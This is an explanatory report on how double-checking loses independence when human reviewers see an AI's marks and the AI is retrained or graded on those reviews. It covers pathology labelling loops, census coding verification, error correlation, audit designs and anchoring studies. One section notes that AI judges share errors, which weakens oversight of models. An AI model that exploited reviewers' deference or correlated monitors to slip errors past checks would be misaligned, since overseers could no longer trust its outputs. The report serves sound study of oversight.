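# Circular reliance between human and AI reviewers: how double-checking loses its independence

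## Review pipelines and the two ways to check a judgement

Hospitals, statistical offices, social media companies and software firms often have two parties judge the same item before a decision becomes final. For example, a second pathologist looks at a biopsy, or a second clerk checks the occupation code on a census form. Each reviewer is meant to catch what the other misses, which works best when the two tend to make mistakes on different items. One of the two is now often an AI system. In many of these arrangements, the person sees the AI's answer before giving their own, and developers later use the person's answer to train or grade the AI, so each can pick up the other's mistakes.

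In this report, a *review pipeline* is a fixed sequence of steps in which people and software judge the same items before a decision is final. A *reader* is the human or AI that judges an item. A *mark* is any visible trace of a judgement: a label, box, score, flag, comment or approval. Pathologists use "annotation" in nearly the same sense; *Pilot study to evaluate tools to collect pathologist annotations* applies it to any mark, segmentation, measurement or label that a pathologist adds to a report or an image.

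### One slide, from first outline to next model

When a skin biopsy arrives at a laboratory, technicians cut it into thin sections, mount them on glass, stain them and scan the slide into a very large digital image. PathologyWatch, an American dermatopathology company, built its laboratory, viewing software and an AI model called Mihm around this process. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* (Requa, Godard and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as a closed loop. Mihm divides the image into small patches and scores each one for five types of lesion. Patches that score above 0.8 count as positive, and the densest clusters of them become regions of interest, which another model uses to diagnose the whole slide. The dermatopathologist can then open an overlay that circles the tissue that led to the diagnosis.

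Suppose a slide has basal cell carcinoma in two places and the model has found only the larger one. The pathologist opens the overlay, sees carcinoma inside the model's outline, agrees and signs out the case. The diagnosis is correct but the outline is incomplete, and routine work doesn't require anyone to report that.

The case then goes back to the developers. In the procedure Requa and colleagues describe, software compares the model's diagnosis of each slide with the dermatopathologist's. If both are positive for the same lesion, the model's map of positive patches, minus its low-confidence regions, becomes the outline for the next round of training. A second dermatopathologist reviews the result, and the team drops any slide on which the two doctors disagree. The doctors have supplied the diagnosis and had a chance to object to the outline, but the model drew it. Tissue outside the outline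 counts as negative, so the next model is trained to treat the smaller tumour as ordinary skin.

Working like this makes sense because experts' time is scarce and drawing round nests of cells by hand is slow. The Mihm team still made 106,692 annotations by hand by March 2022, for a training subset of 2,188 slides. It used the machine-made outlines to draw on a further 5,161 slides from daily cases.

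The last step is grading the new model. PanNuke, a public collection of labelled cell nuclei from 19 tissue types, illustrates this step better than Mihm, whose published test concerned diagnoses of whole slides, on labels that at least two dermatopathologists had agreed on. *PanNuke Dataset Extension, Insights and Baselines* (Gamper, Koohbanani and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team first trained networks on existing public datasets, then ran them over new images to place and classify a dot on each nucleus. Pathologists verified and relabelled the dots, and the team retrained the model on the corrected set. Seven rounds of this yielded 189,744 nuclei. A separate program expanded each verified dot into a full outline. The team then split this one collection into training, validation and test sets, and scored several new models on it.

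The pathologists' checks in those rounds did remove errors. One of the networks mistook skin pigment for nuclei, for example, and the verified dots kept that pigment out of the final outlines. But an error that the pathologists missed could end up in both the training data and the test data. With the two tumours, a new model that found the smaller one would be scored as making a false positive, while a model that also missed it would not be penalised.

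Other medical datasets share parts of this design. For *Dataset of Segmented Nuclei in Hematoxylin and Eosin Stained Histopathology Images* (2020), three graduate students supervised by two pathologists corrected a model's outlines in 1,356 image patches, and the corrected outlines were used to grade automatic ones. The radiologists who set the tumour labels in *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for cancer detection on CT scans, could see an automatic tumour proposal as they worked. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), a prototype AI placed the first cell markers, and experts verified them and added the cells it had missed. *Artificial Intelligence in 3D Aortic CTA Segmentation for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Management*, a review of software for measuring aortic aneurysms, presents feeding corrections back to the model as a benefit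 because each one can help to refine it, though this depends on the physician making the correction.

The same circle can arise in content moderation. A classifier flags a post as hate speech, a moderator who sees the flag upholds it, and the company stores the decision as a training example and a test case for the next classifier. If the moderator upheld the flag mainly because the classifier had raised it, the next classifier learns from the earlier classifier's output, recorded as a human decision.

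In code review, an AI tool comments on a proposed change to a program, and the human reviewer reads the comment before reading the code and approving the change. If the tool's developers later treat such approvals as proof that the code or the comments were good, they are grading the tool partly on its own influence over the reviewer.

### Circular reliance and the labels it runs through

*Circular reliance* means that a human reviewer leans on an AI's marks while the AI's developers use the human's marks to train, prompt or grade it. It is easily confused with *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which covers only the human's reliance on the AI. Reliance in one direction is not circular. A pathologist can over-trust a model that never changes, which affects only the cases that pathologist reads, and developers can retrain a model on labels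 from people who never saw its output, which is ordinary machine learning. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, describe circular reliance as a recursive cycle in which the datasets that people and AI produce together train the systems that will later influence people. The strength of automation bias in pathology remains uncertain. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a test of software for grading prostate biopsies, calls it an important but incompletely characterised risk there.

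Both halves involve the *reference standard*, the set of labels that count as correct when someone grades a reader or a model. It is usually called "ground truth", though most such labels are less certain than that name implies. Pathologists often disagree with one another, and *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of a standard as a fundamental difficulty in evaluating diagnostic AI. It lists a consensus of several experts, extra laboratory tests such as molecular assays, and the patient's later outcome as candidates. An AI's marks on a slide can influence some of these standards more than others. They may change an expert consensus if the experts saw them, but they don't affect the result of a molecular assay.

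### Dependent and independent verification

Survey statisticians faced the machine-to-person half of this problem decades ago, with a clerk instead of a machine. In a census, someone must code each written answer about a person's work, which means assigning it a number from a long list of occupations or industries. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) reports that coding took more than 300 person-years in the 1970 Swedish census, and that error rates of 10 to 20 percent were not uncommon for occupation and industry. Statistical offices therefore had a second clerk verify the codes, in one of two ways.

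In *dependent verification*, clerk A writes down a code, and clerk B sees that code while deciding whether it is correct. If B thinks it is wrong, B changes it; otherwise it stands.

In *independent verification*, B codes the same answer without seeing A's code. A person or computer then compares the two codes and applies a rule fixed in advance. The American census of 1960 used three coders and took the majority code. The American and Swedish censuses of 1970 used a cheaper version, which starts with two coders and adds a third only when they differ. Medicine uses a similar method called *arbitration*, in which another reader settles the cases on which the first two disagree.

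Under the dependent method, B tends to leave A's wrong codes alone. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that half of them pass unchanged, and the office had some evidence for this. When it planned the control of coding for its 1965 census, nobody proposed any method but dependent verification. The office later learned of discouraging results from the US Bureau of the Census, and in 1967 it tested its own system. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded samples of forms that had already been verified. The majority code counted as correct, and an expert decided the cases in which all three differed. The analysts could then count the errors before and after verification.

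In one sample, verification reduced the number of errors from 19 to 9 among 1,147 codes for an easy item, a person's relationship to the head of the household. Industry, which needed a three-digit code, was much harder to code correctly. The original coders made 80 errors in 548 codes, or 14.6 percent, and verification removed about a third of them, leaving 53.

These figures probably make the verifiers look somewhat worse than they were. The three skilled coders all agreed on industry in only 86 percent of cases, and a clerk who sided with the outvoted coder still received an error. Lyberg points this out, but adds that the estimated reductions are still far below 100 percent. He also reports that the skilled coders who set the "true" codes for the 1970 census often changed their minds when they coded the same material twice, so reference standards can be weak outside pathology too.

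Offices use dependent verification because it is quick, causes little disruption and is comparatively cheap, although in 1965 it still cost more than a fifth as much as the original coding. Independent verification requires a complete second judgement, and the office must also hide the first. Clerks can mask the codes on the form, which is clumsy, or copy the forms, which is expensive; Lyberg preferred to have the codes written on separate sheets for a computer to match. Independent verification is also slower, and supervisors may learn late that a coder's work is deteriorating. Cost kept Statistics Sweden from using it throughout the 1970 census. But by 1986 it had more or less replaced dependent verification there, because it caught more errors and showed more clearly what kind they were.

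Lyberg infers from the rule of thumb that having weaker coders check stronger ones can leave fewer errors than the usual reverse arrangement. Suppose one group of coders has an error rate of 20 percent and another 10 percent, and verifiers from either group catch half of the errors they see. Having the stronger group check the weaker group's work leaves 10 percent of the codes wrong, while reversing the order leaves 5 percent. Managers resisted the idea. The calculation assumes that the catch rate is the same whichever group does the checking. Lyberg considered the rate fairly stable, but the two samples above, with reductions of 53 and 34 percent, suggest that it varies with the difficulty of the item.

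Hiding the first coder's code from the second does not guarantee that they err separately. Lyberg repeats an example that K. Harris gave in 1974 from the coding of American death certificates. An instruction tells coders to enter 111 when a certificate lists diagnosis X. A later instruction tells them to change this to 123 if the certificate also lists diagnosis Y. Two careless coders who stop reading after the first instruction will both enter 111 and outvote a careful colleague who entered 123, and the office will attribute the error to the careful coder. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders were dragging down good ones in this way and rejected the hypothesis, but Lyberg thought that it must happen occasionally. A British series of tests from 1977 found the majority code wrong in 0.7 to 1.8 percent of cases. That rate is small compared with the errors that dependent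 verification left uncorrected, and it rests on a single expert's judgement, but it shows that coders who work independently can still make the same errors, so the independence of their errors has to be measured.

Beck and colleagues apply the framework to AI. In *pre-annotation*, a model proposes labels and annotators confirm or correct them, so the model plays the role of clerk A and the annotator plays clerk B. Survey researchers explain B's leniency by saying that people save effort, rely on shortcuts, defer to sources they like or trust, and expect a system to have some logic behind it. These explanations apply easily to annotators too.

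When a pipeline combines the two methods, its reviewers can seem more independent than they are. For *AMPLIFAI* (2026), a collection of liver CT scans, a resident and an attending physician annotated each case independently. But after the first five cases, a model supplied the outlines that annotators worked from, and the team retrained that model as corrected cases came in. Annotators who start from the same outline can repeat the same mistake even if they never see each other's work.

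Pathology also has a procedure close to the independent method. In what Yousef and colleagues call silent deployment, a laboratory runs the AI on incoming cases but withholds its output from clinicians, so the two sets of judgements are made separately and can be compared. Mihm's viewer falls between the two methods because it hides the AI's result until the pathologist opens the overlay. Pathologists can examine the case before seeing the result, but they don't have to.

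### Three uses of a second check

Organisations use the second judgement for three purposes, sometimes all at once, and how much the choice of method matters depends on the purpose.

- **Catching errors.** A second reader who defers to the first lets more mistakes through, but those that remain are at least fewer than before. The industry codes of 1965 were better with dependent verification than without it.
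- **Estimating an error rate.** Here deference distorts the figure itself. If a verifier catches half of the errors and makes no wrong changes, a batch with 10 percent of its codes wrong will appear to have 5 percent wrong. The more the verifier defers, the better the first reader's work appears to be.
- **Producing labels.** A missed error now outlives the case in which it occurred. The patient with two tumours received the correct diagnosis, but the next model has learned to pass over tissue like the smaller one, and the labels that should expose the fault may contain it too.

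## What independence between two checks means and how to measure its loss

If two readers each miss 10 percent of cancers and their errors are independent, together they miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. This product rule is the usual argument for a second check. ISMP Canada's *Double-Checking* (2003), a column for hospital pharmacists, used it to argue that checks are worth the time. If pharmacies make a mistake in 5 percent of the prescriptions they fill, and checkers overlook 5 percent of those mistakes, only 0.25 percent of prescriptions reach patients with a mistake. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, applies the same arithmetic to two AI models. When both models give the same label, the pipeline accepts it without human review, because two models that err independently will rarely make the same mistake on the same field.

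The pharmacy calculation is correct if checkers overlook 5 percent of the particular mistakes that the first person made. The chance that both err is the chance that A errs times the chance that B errs *given that A has erred*. People seldom know the second number, so they use a miss rate for B from another source, in this case research on how well people check the work of others. If checkers caught only half of the mistakes, as in Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb, 2.5 percent of prescriptions would go out wrong, ten times the column's figure.

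ISMP Canada recognized that two checks can fail together. Its column distinguishes errors that arise in one person's mind, which a colleague is unlikely to repeat, from errors that arise from the task, such as misreading a screen on which decimal points are hard to see. Two people who look at that screen will probably make the same mistake, like the two careless coders of death certificates. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* defines an independent check much as the statistical offices did, by whether the checkers know each other's results, but checkers who don't know each other's results can still both misread the screen.

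### Why readers who never communicate still miss together

Two readers are *conditionally independent* if one reader's error on a given item does not change the chance that the other errs on that item. They are fully independent if the same is true of an item drawn at random from the whole stream, whose difficulty is unknown. The product rule requires full independence, but keeping the readers apart secures only conditional independence.

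Suppose two readers check scans containing 1,000 cancers, of which 800 are easy to see and 200 are hard, and neither sees the other's marks. Each reader misses 2 percent of the easy cancers (16) and 42 percent of the hard ones (84), or 10 percent overall. The product rule, which multiplies the two readers' miss rates, works within each group. Both readers miss 0.04 percent of the easy cancers (less than one) and 17.6 percent of the hard ones (about 35). Both therefore miss about 36 cancers in total, whereas the product rule applied to the whole batch gives 10. The overall estimate is too low because a cancer that reader A missed is probably a hard one, so the chance that B missed it too is 36 percent rather than 10.

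The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + cov(a, b)

Here a(x) is the chance that A misses item x, and b(x) is the same for B. The covariance is the average, over all items, of the product of two differences, a(x) minus A's average and b(x) minus B's average. In the example, both readers' miss rates are 8 percentage points below their average on easy cancers and 32 points above it on hard ones. The covariance is therefore 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256, and adding the 0.01 from the product rule gives 0.0356, or about 36 in 1,000.

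In the 1980s, reliability engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program, so that one version would work where another failed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently by running 27 of them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the result put many American engineers off the method. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that the method still improved reliability on average. When Knight and Leveson combined the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single version, although some trios were worse than some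 single versions.

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985, in which they defined the difficulty of an input as the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If two teams draw their programs separately from that population, the programs fail independently on any one input, and the covariance in the formula becomes the variance of difficulty across inputs. A variance is never negative, so two such programs match the product rule only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise they fail together more often than the rule predicts. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99 percent of the traffic and never causes a failure. A single program fails 0.58 percent of the time. The product rule predicts that both programs in a pair will fail 0.0034 percent of the time, but the correct figure is 0.37 percent,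 over a hundred times as much.

That result applies to readers of the same kind, such as two radiologists with the same training. A person and a machine may find different things difficult, and Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this in 1989. Suppose that the second reader above is an AI that also misses 42 percent of a hard fifth of cancers and 2 percent of the rest, but that none of the cancers in its hard fifth are hard for the person. The covariance is now negative, and together they miss about 4 cancers in 1,000, fewer than the product rule predicts. This is the best argument for pairing people with machines. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming such a pattern in a real system, and concluded that engineers have to measure the dependence. They also warn that a partner with different weaknesses is a poor choice if it fails much more often overall.

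### How much do separated readers overlap?

Covariance rises and falls with the error rates, so researchers usually rescale it to a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 under independence. For the two readers who find the same fifth of the cancers hard, the correlation is 0.28. The raw agreement rate is a poor substitute because it mostly reflects accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, notes that two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time and err independently will still agree on 90.5 percent of items. The usual correction, called error consistency or kappa, divides the agreement in excess of chance by the largest excess possible. The two readers in the example agree on 87 percent of the cancers, and chance would give 82 percent, so kappa is 5 points out of a possible 18, which is again 0.28.

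*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) compares a commercial AI system with radiologists on mammograms taken in Norwegian breast screening from 2004 to 2021. Two radiologists had already read each mammogram without seeing the AI's scores, so neither check influenced the other. The women had 7,789 cancers, including those found at screening and those that came to light in the following two years. If the AI flags the 10 percent of examinations it scores highest, it misses 1,551 of the cancers, or 19.9 percent. The radiologists missed 1,812, or 23.3 percent. If these misses were independent, the product rule gives 361 cancers missed by both, or 4.6 percent. The actual number was 1,120, or 14.4 percent.

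Some of those 1,120 tumours were probably invisible or not yet present when the women were screened, so no reader could have found them, and they inflate the overlap. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter definition of a missed cancer. It started with 729 Australian cancer patients whose previous mammograms two radiologists had passed as normal, and counted a cancer as missed only if experts could see it on those mammograms in hindsight and judged that someone should have acted on it. One AI model found 83 percent of these missed cancers and 90 percent of the others, and a second found 80 and 87 percent. The cancers the radiologists missed were therefore also harder for the models, but the gap is far smaller than in the Norwegian study. The two studies differ too much in design to show how much of that difference comes from invisible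 tumours.

The overlap between two checks' errors can also depend on the type of error. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two programs that detect machine-written text. Across 1.77 million pages written by people, both programs wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On machine-written text, their misses had a correlation of 0.27. The correlation was still 0.26 among texts of similar length, so length explains little of it. Measuring only the false alarms would have made the programs look independent.

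A person is probably a better second check on a model than another model is. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a test of whether people and models can spot fabricated legal evidence, four AI models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84. The correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that stronger models share more of their errors, so a panel of AI judges provides fewer independent votes than it has members. This raises doubts about pipelines like *Double Triangle Annotation*, which uses two models with different architectures so that they will make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that architecture does affect how much models' errors overlap,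 but *Great Models Think Alike* suggests that changing it may not be enough.

### A model of the reader who sees the machine's marks

In most of the relevant pipelines, the person sees the AI's marks before deciding. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models an early case, in which a program marked places on mammograms for readers to examine. The reader then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The model covers missed cancers but not false alarms.

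Their first version, the parallel model, follows the way the program's designers meant people to use it. The reader studies the films alone, then looks at the prompts, then reconsiders. The work has two parts, noticing a suspicious feature and judging whether it is cancer. Either the reader or the machine can do the noticing, but only the reader judges. A cancer slips through in one of two ways:

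P(miss) = P(neither notices it) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader misjudges it)

The first term is the joint miss rate from before, so it equals the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance. If readers behaved like this, a machine would help a lot, because a lapse of attention by one party would matter only when the other lapsed too.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers behave like this. Noticing and judging may not be separate steps, and an observer cannot record where one ends and the other begins. A reader may also judge a feature differently because the machine marked it. Nothing in the clinic stops a reader from looking at the prompts first, which is quicker.

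They therefore turned to a sequential model, in which the machine marks the case and the reader decides with the marks in view. Write Hf for "the human fails", Mf for "the machine fails" and Ms for "the machine succeeds", with a vertical bar for "given that":

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf) × P(Mf)

This equation is true by definition, whatever the marks do to the reader. It becomes informative when an analyst applies it separately to different classes of case and looks at the difference between the reader's two failure rates, which is the *coherence index*:

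t(x) = P(Hf|Mf) − P(Hf|Ms), for cases of class x

The index t is 1 if the reader is right exactly when the machine is right, and 0 if the reader fails equally often whether the machine is right or wrong. Within a class, the reader's overall failure rate is P(Hf|Ms) + P(Mf) × t, so t is the number of extra reader failures for each extra machine failure.

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures. In the table, "trial" means a controlled study and "field" means everyday screening. Difficult cancers are more common in the trial than in the field.

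| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Share of cancers in the field | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Machine fails | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails when the machine fails | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Reader fails when the machine succeeds | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Coherence index t | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader fails overall | 0.143 | 0.605 |

Readers miss 23.5% of the cancers in the trial but 18.9% in the field, only because a larger share of the field's cancers are easy. Suppose the developers could make the machine ten times better on either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. Improving it on the easy cancers, which are 90% of those in the field, would lower the field failure rate from 18.9% to 18.7%, while improving it on the difficult ones would lower the rate to 17.1%.

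On its own, the machine starts out missing 10.4 percent of cancers in the field. The first improvement cuts this to 4.7 percent and the second only to 6.7 percent, so a buyer who compared only these scores would pick the machine that helps readers less. Readers do nearly as well on easy cancers when the machine fails, so its extra successes there help them little. Even with a machine that never failed, readers would miss 16.6 percent of cancers, because they sometimes dismiss what it has correctly marked. Improving the machine could lower readers' miss rate by at most 2.3 percentage points, and about nine tenths of that gain would come from difficult cancers.

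Calculating from averages underestimates how many cancers readers miss in the field. There, t averages 0.086 across the cancers, and combining that with the machine's average failure rate gives a predicted miss rate of 0.175. The true rate is 0.189 because the machine fails most often on the cancers where its failures matter most. Strigini and colleagues show that the difference is again a covariance, this time between the machine's failure rate and t.

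All these predictions assume that readers react to the new machine as they did to the old one. If readers sensed that the machine had improved, they might relax, and t would rise. Strigini and colleagues thought this unlikely to happen quickly in screening, where fewer than 1 percent of women have cancer and a reader seldom sees the machine miss a cancer.

### What a high coherence index can mean

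Strigini and colleagues warn against reading t as a measure of how strongly the machine influences the reader. A class of cases that looks uniform may contain easier cases, on which both tend to succeed, and harder ones, on which both tend to fail. The index for the class will then be high even if the reader ignores the machine.

Readers A and B never see each other's marks, yet over all 1,000 cancers B misses 36 percent of those that A misses and 7 percent of those that A finds, so t is 0.28. However, t is zero among the easy cancers alone and among the hard ones alone. In the Norwegian data, where influence was impossible, the radiologists missed 72 percent of the cancers that the AI missed and 11 percent of those that it found, so t is 0.61, higher than any value in the table above.

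Dividing cases into finer classes helps, but nobody can be sure of having found every feature that makes a case hard. A low t also doesn't prove that the machine is harmless. Readers who have learned to ignore its prompts will have a t of zero, but the prompts may still distract them.

In a hypothetical example, an AI misses 10 percent of cancers, and so does a person working alone. When the person sees the AI's marks, they miss 5 percent of the cancers that the AI found and 50 percent of those that it missed, so t is 0.45. Out of 1,000 cancers, the AI misses 100, and the person misses 50 of those. Both therefore miss the same 5 percent of cancers, five times the 1 percent that the product rule gives. The person also misses 45 of the 900 that the AI found. Their total is 95 misses, or 9.5 percent, barely better than the 10 percent they missed alone.

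Two quite different situations could lie behind these figures, depending on which cancers the person would have missed without the AI:

| Cancers the person misses, out of 1,000 | Alone, if errors are independent | Alone, if both find the same cancers hard | With the AI's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 100 the AI missed | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Among the 900 the AI found | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 95 |

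In the first situation, the AI's marks help the person find 45 cancers they would have missed alone, but also lead them to miss 40 they would have found, because they have stopped looking where the AI marked nothing. The hospital could do much better by hiding the marks until the person has finished, then following up everything that either of them flagged. It would miss only 10 cancers, though it would have more false alarms. In the second situation, the marks help the person find 5 more cancers and cause no misses, but the person was never an independent check. Hiding the marks would still leave 50 cancers that neither finds, and the hospital would need a different AI or another kind of test to find them. Most pipelines record only the right-hand column, which is the same in both situations.

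The 50 percent in this example is close to a figure that engineers have used for decades. THERP, a method for estimating human error in nuclear plants, has an analyst choose one of five levels of dependence between successive actions. At the "high" level, the chance of a second error is halfway between its normal rate and certainty, so a 5 percent error rate becomes 52.5 percent. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that these levels never had a documented basis. They estimated dependence from the errors of students who operated a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 percent, where 0 means no dependence and 100 percent means complete dependence. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, so the spread may be mostly noise. Yang and Park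 also had to borrow the normal error rate from another handbook, because they assumed that earlier actions had already affected every action in the experiment. A hospital that has only recorded readers with the AI switched on also cannot get their normal error rate from its own data.

### What a pipeline has to record

To separate shared difficulty from influence, an organisation needs reviewers' judgements made without seeing the AI's output, judgements on the same kinds of item made after seeing it, the output itself, and a correct answer that came from neither the reviewers nor the AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an audit of this kind for hospitals that plan to use a language model. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without the model. The auditors then run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both sets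 of answers against a reference standard chosen in advance, and sort every case into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. This blind phase shows only which errors the model could catch, so the hospital later repeats the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers.

In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8 percent, only the model in 6 percent, and both in 1.5 percent. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5 percent and the model's 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases, and the observed overlap is 2.1 times that. The coherence index is 0.11. Because the clinicians have not yet seen the model's answers, all of this coherence comes from the cases. If the index rises in the second phase on a similar mix of cases, influence is the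 likely reason.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might refuse a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the independent rate, and should set a stricter limit where an error would do serious harm. They know of no hospital that has published a count of this overlap for a language model and its own unaided clinicians.

Joint errors are rare, so the audit has to be large. In the example, 1,000 cases yield just 15 joint errors, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the overlap runs from 0.9 to 2.5 percent. Even if the clinician and the model were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would show that they met the 1.2 limit only 3 percent of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases only 60 percent of the time. Few hospitals could check that many diagnoses, so most could not verify a limit this tight, and a looser one would allow considerable dependence. Research on kappa has the same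 problem. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated a well-known ranking of vision models by how closely their errors resemble people's, and found that every model's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

Having many people read the same items also helps. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, used a trial in which 50 readers each judged 180 mammograms twice, once with computer prompts and once without, in random order. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without prompts, and could then compare the same reader on the same cancer in both conditions. The average effect of the prompts was close to zero, but some readers did better with them and others did worse.

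Each reader can do both reads in one sitting by recording a blind judgement, then seeing the AI's marks and revising if they wish. But readers who have just committed to an answer may stick to it, so the second read can understate how much the marks influence someone who sees them from the start.

The correct answer is the hardest part to obtain, especially for items that both readers passed. A hospital that takes biopsies only when the reader or the AI raises a suspicion will learn about cancers that one missed and the other caught, but never about those that both missed. The Norwegian researchers could count joint misses because a national registry recorded the cancers that appeared later, but they could not count cancers that were not diagnosed within the two years.

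*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) considers the same problem for a hypothetical conference. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submitted papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. The experts did not check the other 800, so the reviewers may have found all of the acceptable papers or as few as 13 percent of them. The overlap between reviewers narrows this range a little. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, 30 came from the first reviewer alone, 30 from the second alone and 6 from both. If the first two reviewers miss papers independently of each other, all three missed about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. If the first two tend to miss the same papers, 150 is a minimum, and the three reviewers found at most 44 percent of the acceptable papers.

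That estimate still depends on an assumption about how the reviewers' errors are related. The conference could avoid relying on this assumption by giving human experts a random sample of the papers that no AI reviewer nominated. If the assumption is right, the experts should find at least 36 acceptable papers on average in a sample of 192. The sample would use up nearly all of the 200 extra expert reviews available to the conference.

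## How seeing an AI's mark changes a human's judgement

Researchers usually test whether an AI's marks influence people by having the same readers judge the same items with and without the marks, a few weeks apart. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) reanalysed the British trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) with 50 mammogram readers. About 28 percent of the readers' recall decisions differed between the two conditions. The marks may have caused some of these changes, but experts often decide differently when they see a case again. An experiment therefore has to show that judgements move towards the AI's output, including when that output is wrong.

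A mark can have this effect in at least four ways. One is *anchoring*, in which the reader starts from the proposed answer and adjusts it too little. If this happens, estimates will shift towards the AI's figure even when the figure is bad. Marks can also direct *attention* to some places and away from others. If so, an eye tracker should record fewer or shorter looks at tumours the AI left unmarked.

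A third possibility is *effort*, since correcting an answer usually takes more work than accepting it. Experimenters can test this by keeping the AI's answers the same and changing only how much work a correction takes. Finally, readers may have learned to *trust* a system that has often been right. To test this, experimenters can give some readers a run of correct outputs and others a run of wrong ones, then compare how the two groups handle the same later items.

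### Pathologists who see a wrong diagnosis

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists diagnose 115 biopsies from the larynx and nearby tissue, once alone and once with an AI model. The two rounds were in random order and at least two weeks apart. The model classified each slide as normal, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia (a more advanced precancerous change) or invasive carcinoma, and displayed a confidence score. Two other specialists had set the reference standard.

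The pathologists recognised 82.7 percent of carcinomas alone and 88.8 percent with the model's help. In 312 readings of carcinoma slides, they missed about 54 without the model and 35 with it. The model was also wrong in 19 of those 35 misses, but the pathologist had made the right diagnosis when working alone in only five of the 19. The other 14 slides seem to have been hard for both, with problems such as crushed tissue or awkwardly angled cuts. In nearly all of the other 16 misses, the model had correctly identified carcinoma, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia. The pathologists therefore missed more carcinomas by rejecting correct output than by switching to wrong output.

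The study's warning about young pathologists comes from a few readings by four people. A recently certified pathologist and a community pathologist who did not specialise in the head and neck accepted badly wrong answers from the model, such as low-grade dysplasia for a carcinoma. Two specialists also missed carcinomas, but called them high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous mistake. The model had given a low confidence score to every slide it got wrong here, but the less experienced pathologists seem to have ignored the scores.

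An earlier study found a larger effect. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), 11 pathologists tried to tell two types of liver cancer apart on 80 slides. When using the assistant, each pathologist uploaded part of the slide and saw the model's probability for each type. Grade 3 tumours are the hardest to classify because they least resemble the tissue they grew from. On these, pathologists were right 76 percent of the time without the model, 95 percent when its prediction was correct and 31 percent when it was wrong.

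The drop from 76 to 31 percent probably overstates the model's influence. The 76 percent covers all grade 3 tumours, while the 31 percent covers only those the model got wrong, which were probably harder for people too. Kiani and colleagues also made a fairer comparison. Among cases of all grades that the model got wrong, seeing its prediction cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of what they were without it. If that ratio also held for grade 3, unaided accuracy on the grade 3 tumours the model got wrong would have been roughly 64 percent, and the model's influence would explain about 33 of the 45 percentage points.

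*Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology* (Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues, 2024) cites another pathology study, on prostate biopsies, that found a smaller effect. Pathologists changed a small number of correct readings to incorrect ones after seeing an AI's result.

### Anchoring on a number or a category

Before ordering some genetic tests, pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI, a working model, detected cells accurately on about half of the images and made many errors on the rest. A ten-second countdown put the experts under time pressure for half of the images in each round.

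A common measure of anchoring is the weight a person gives to advice:

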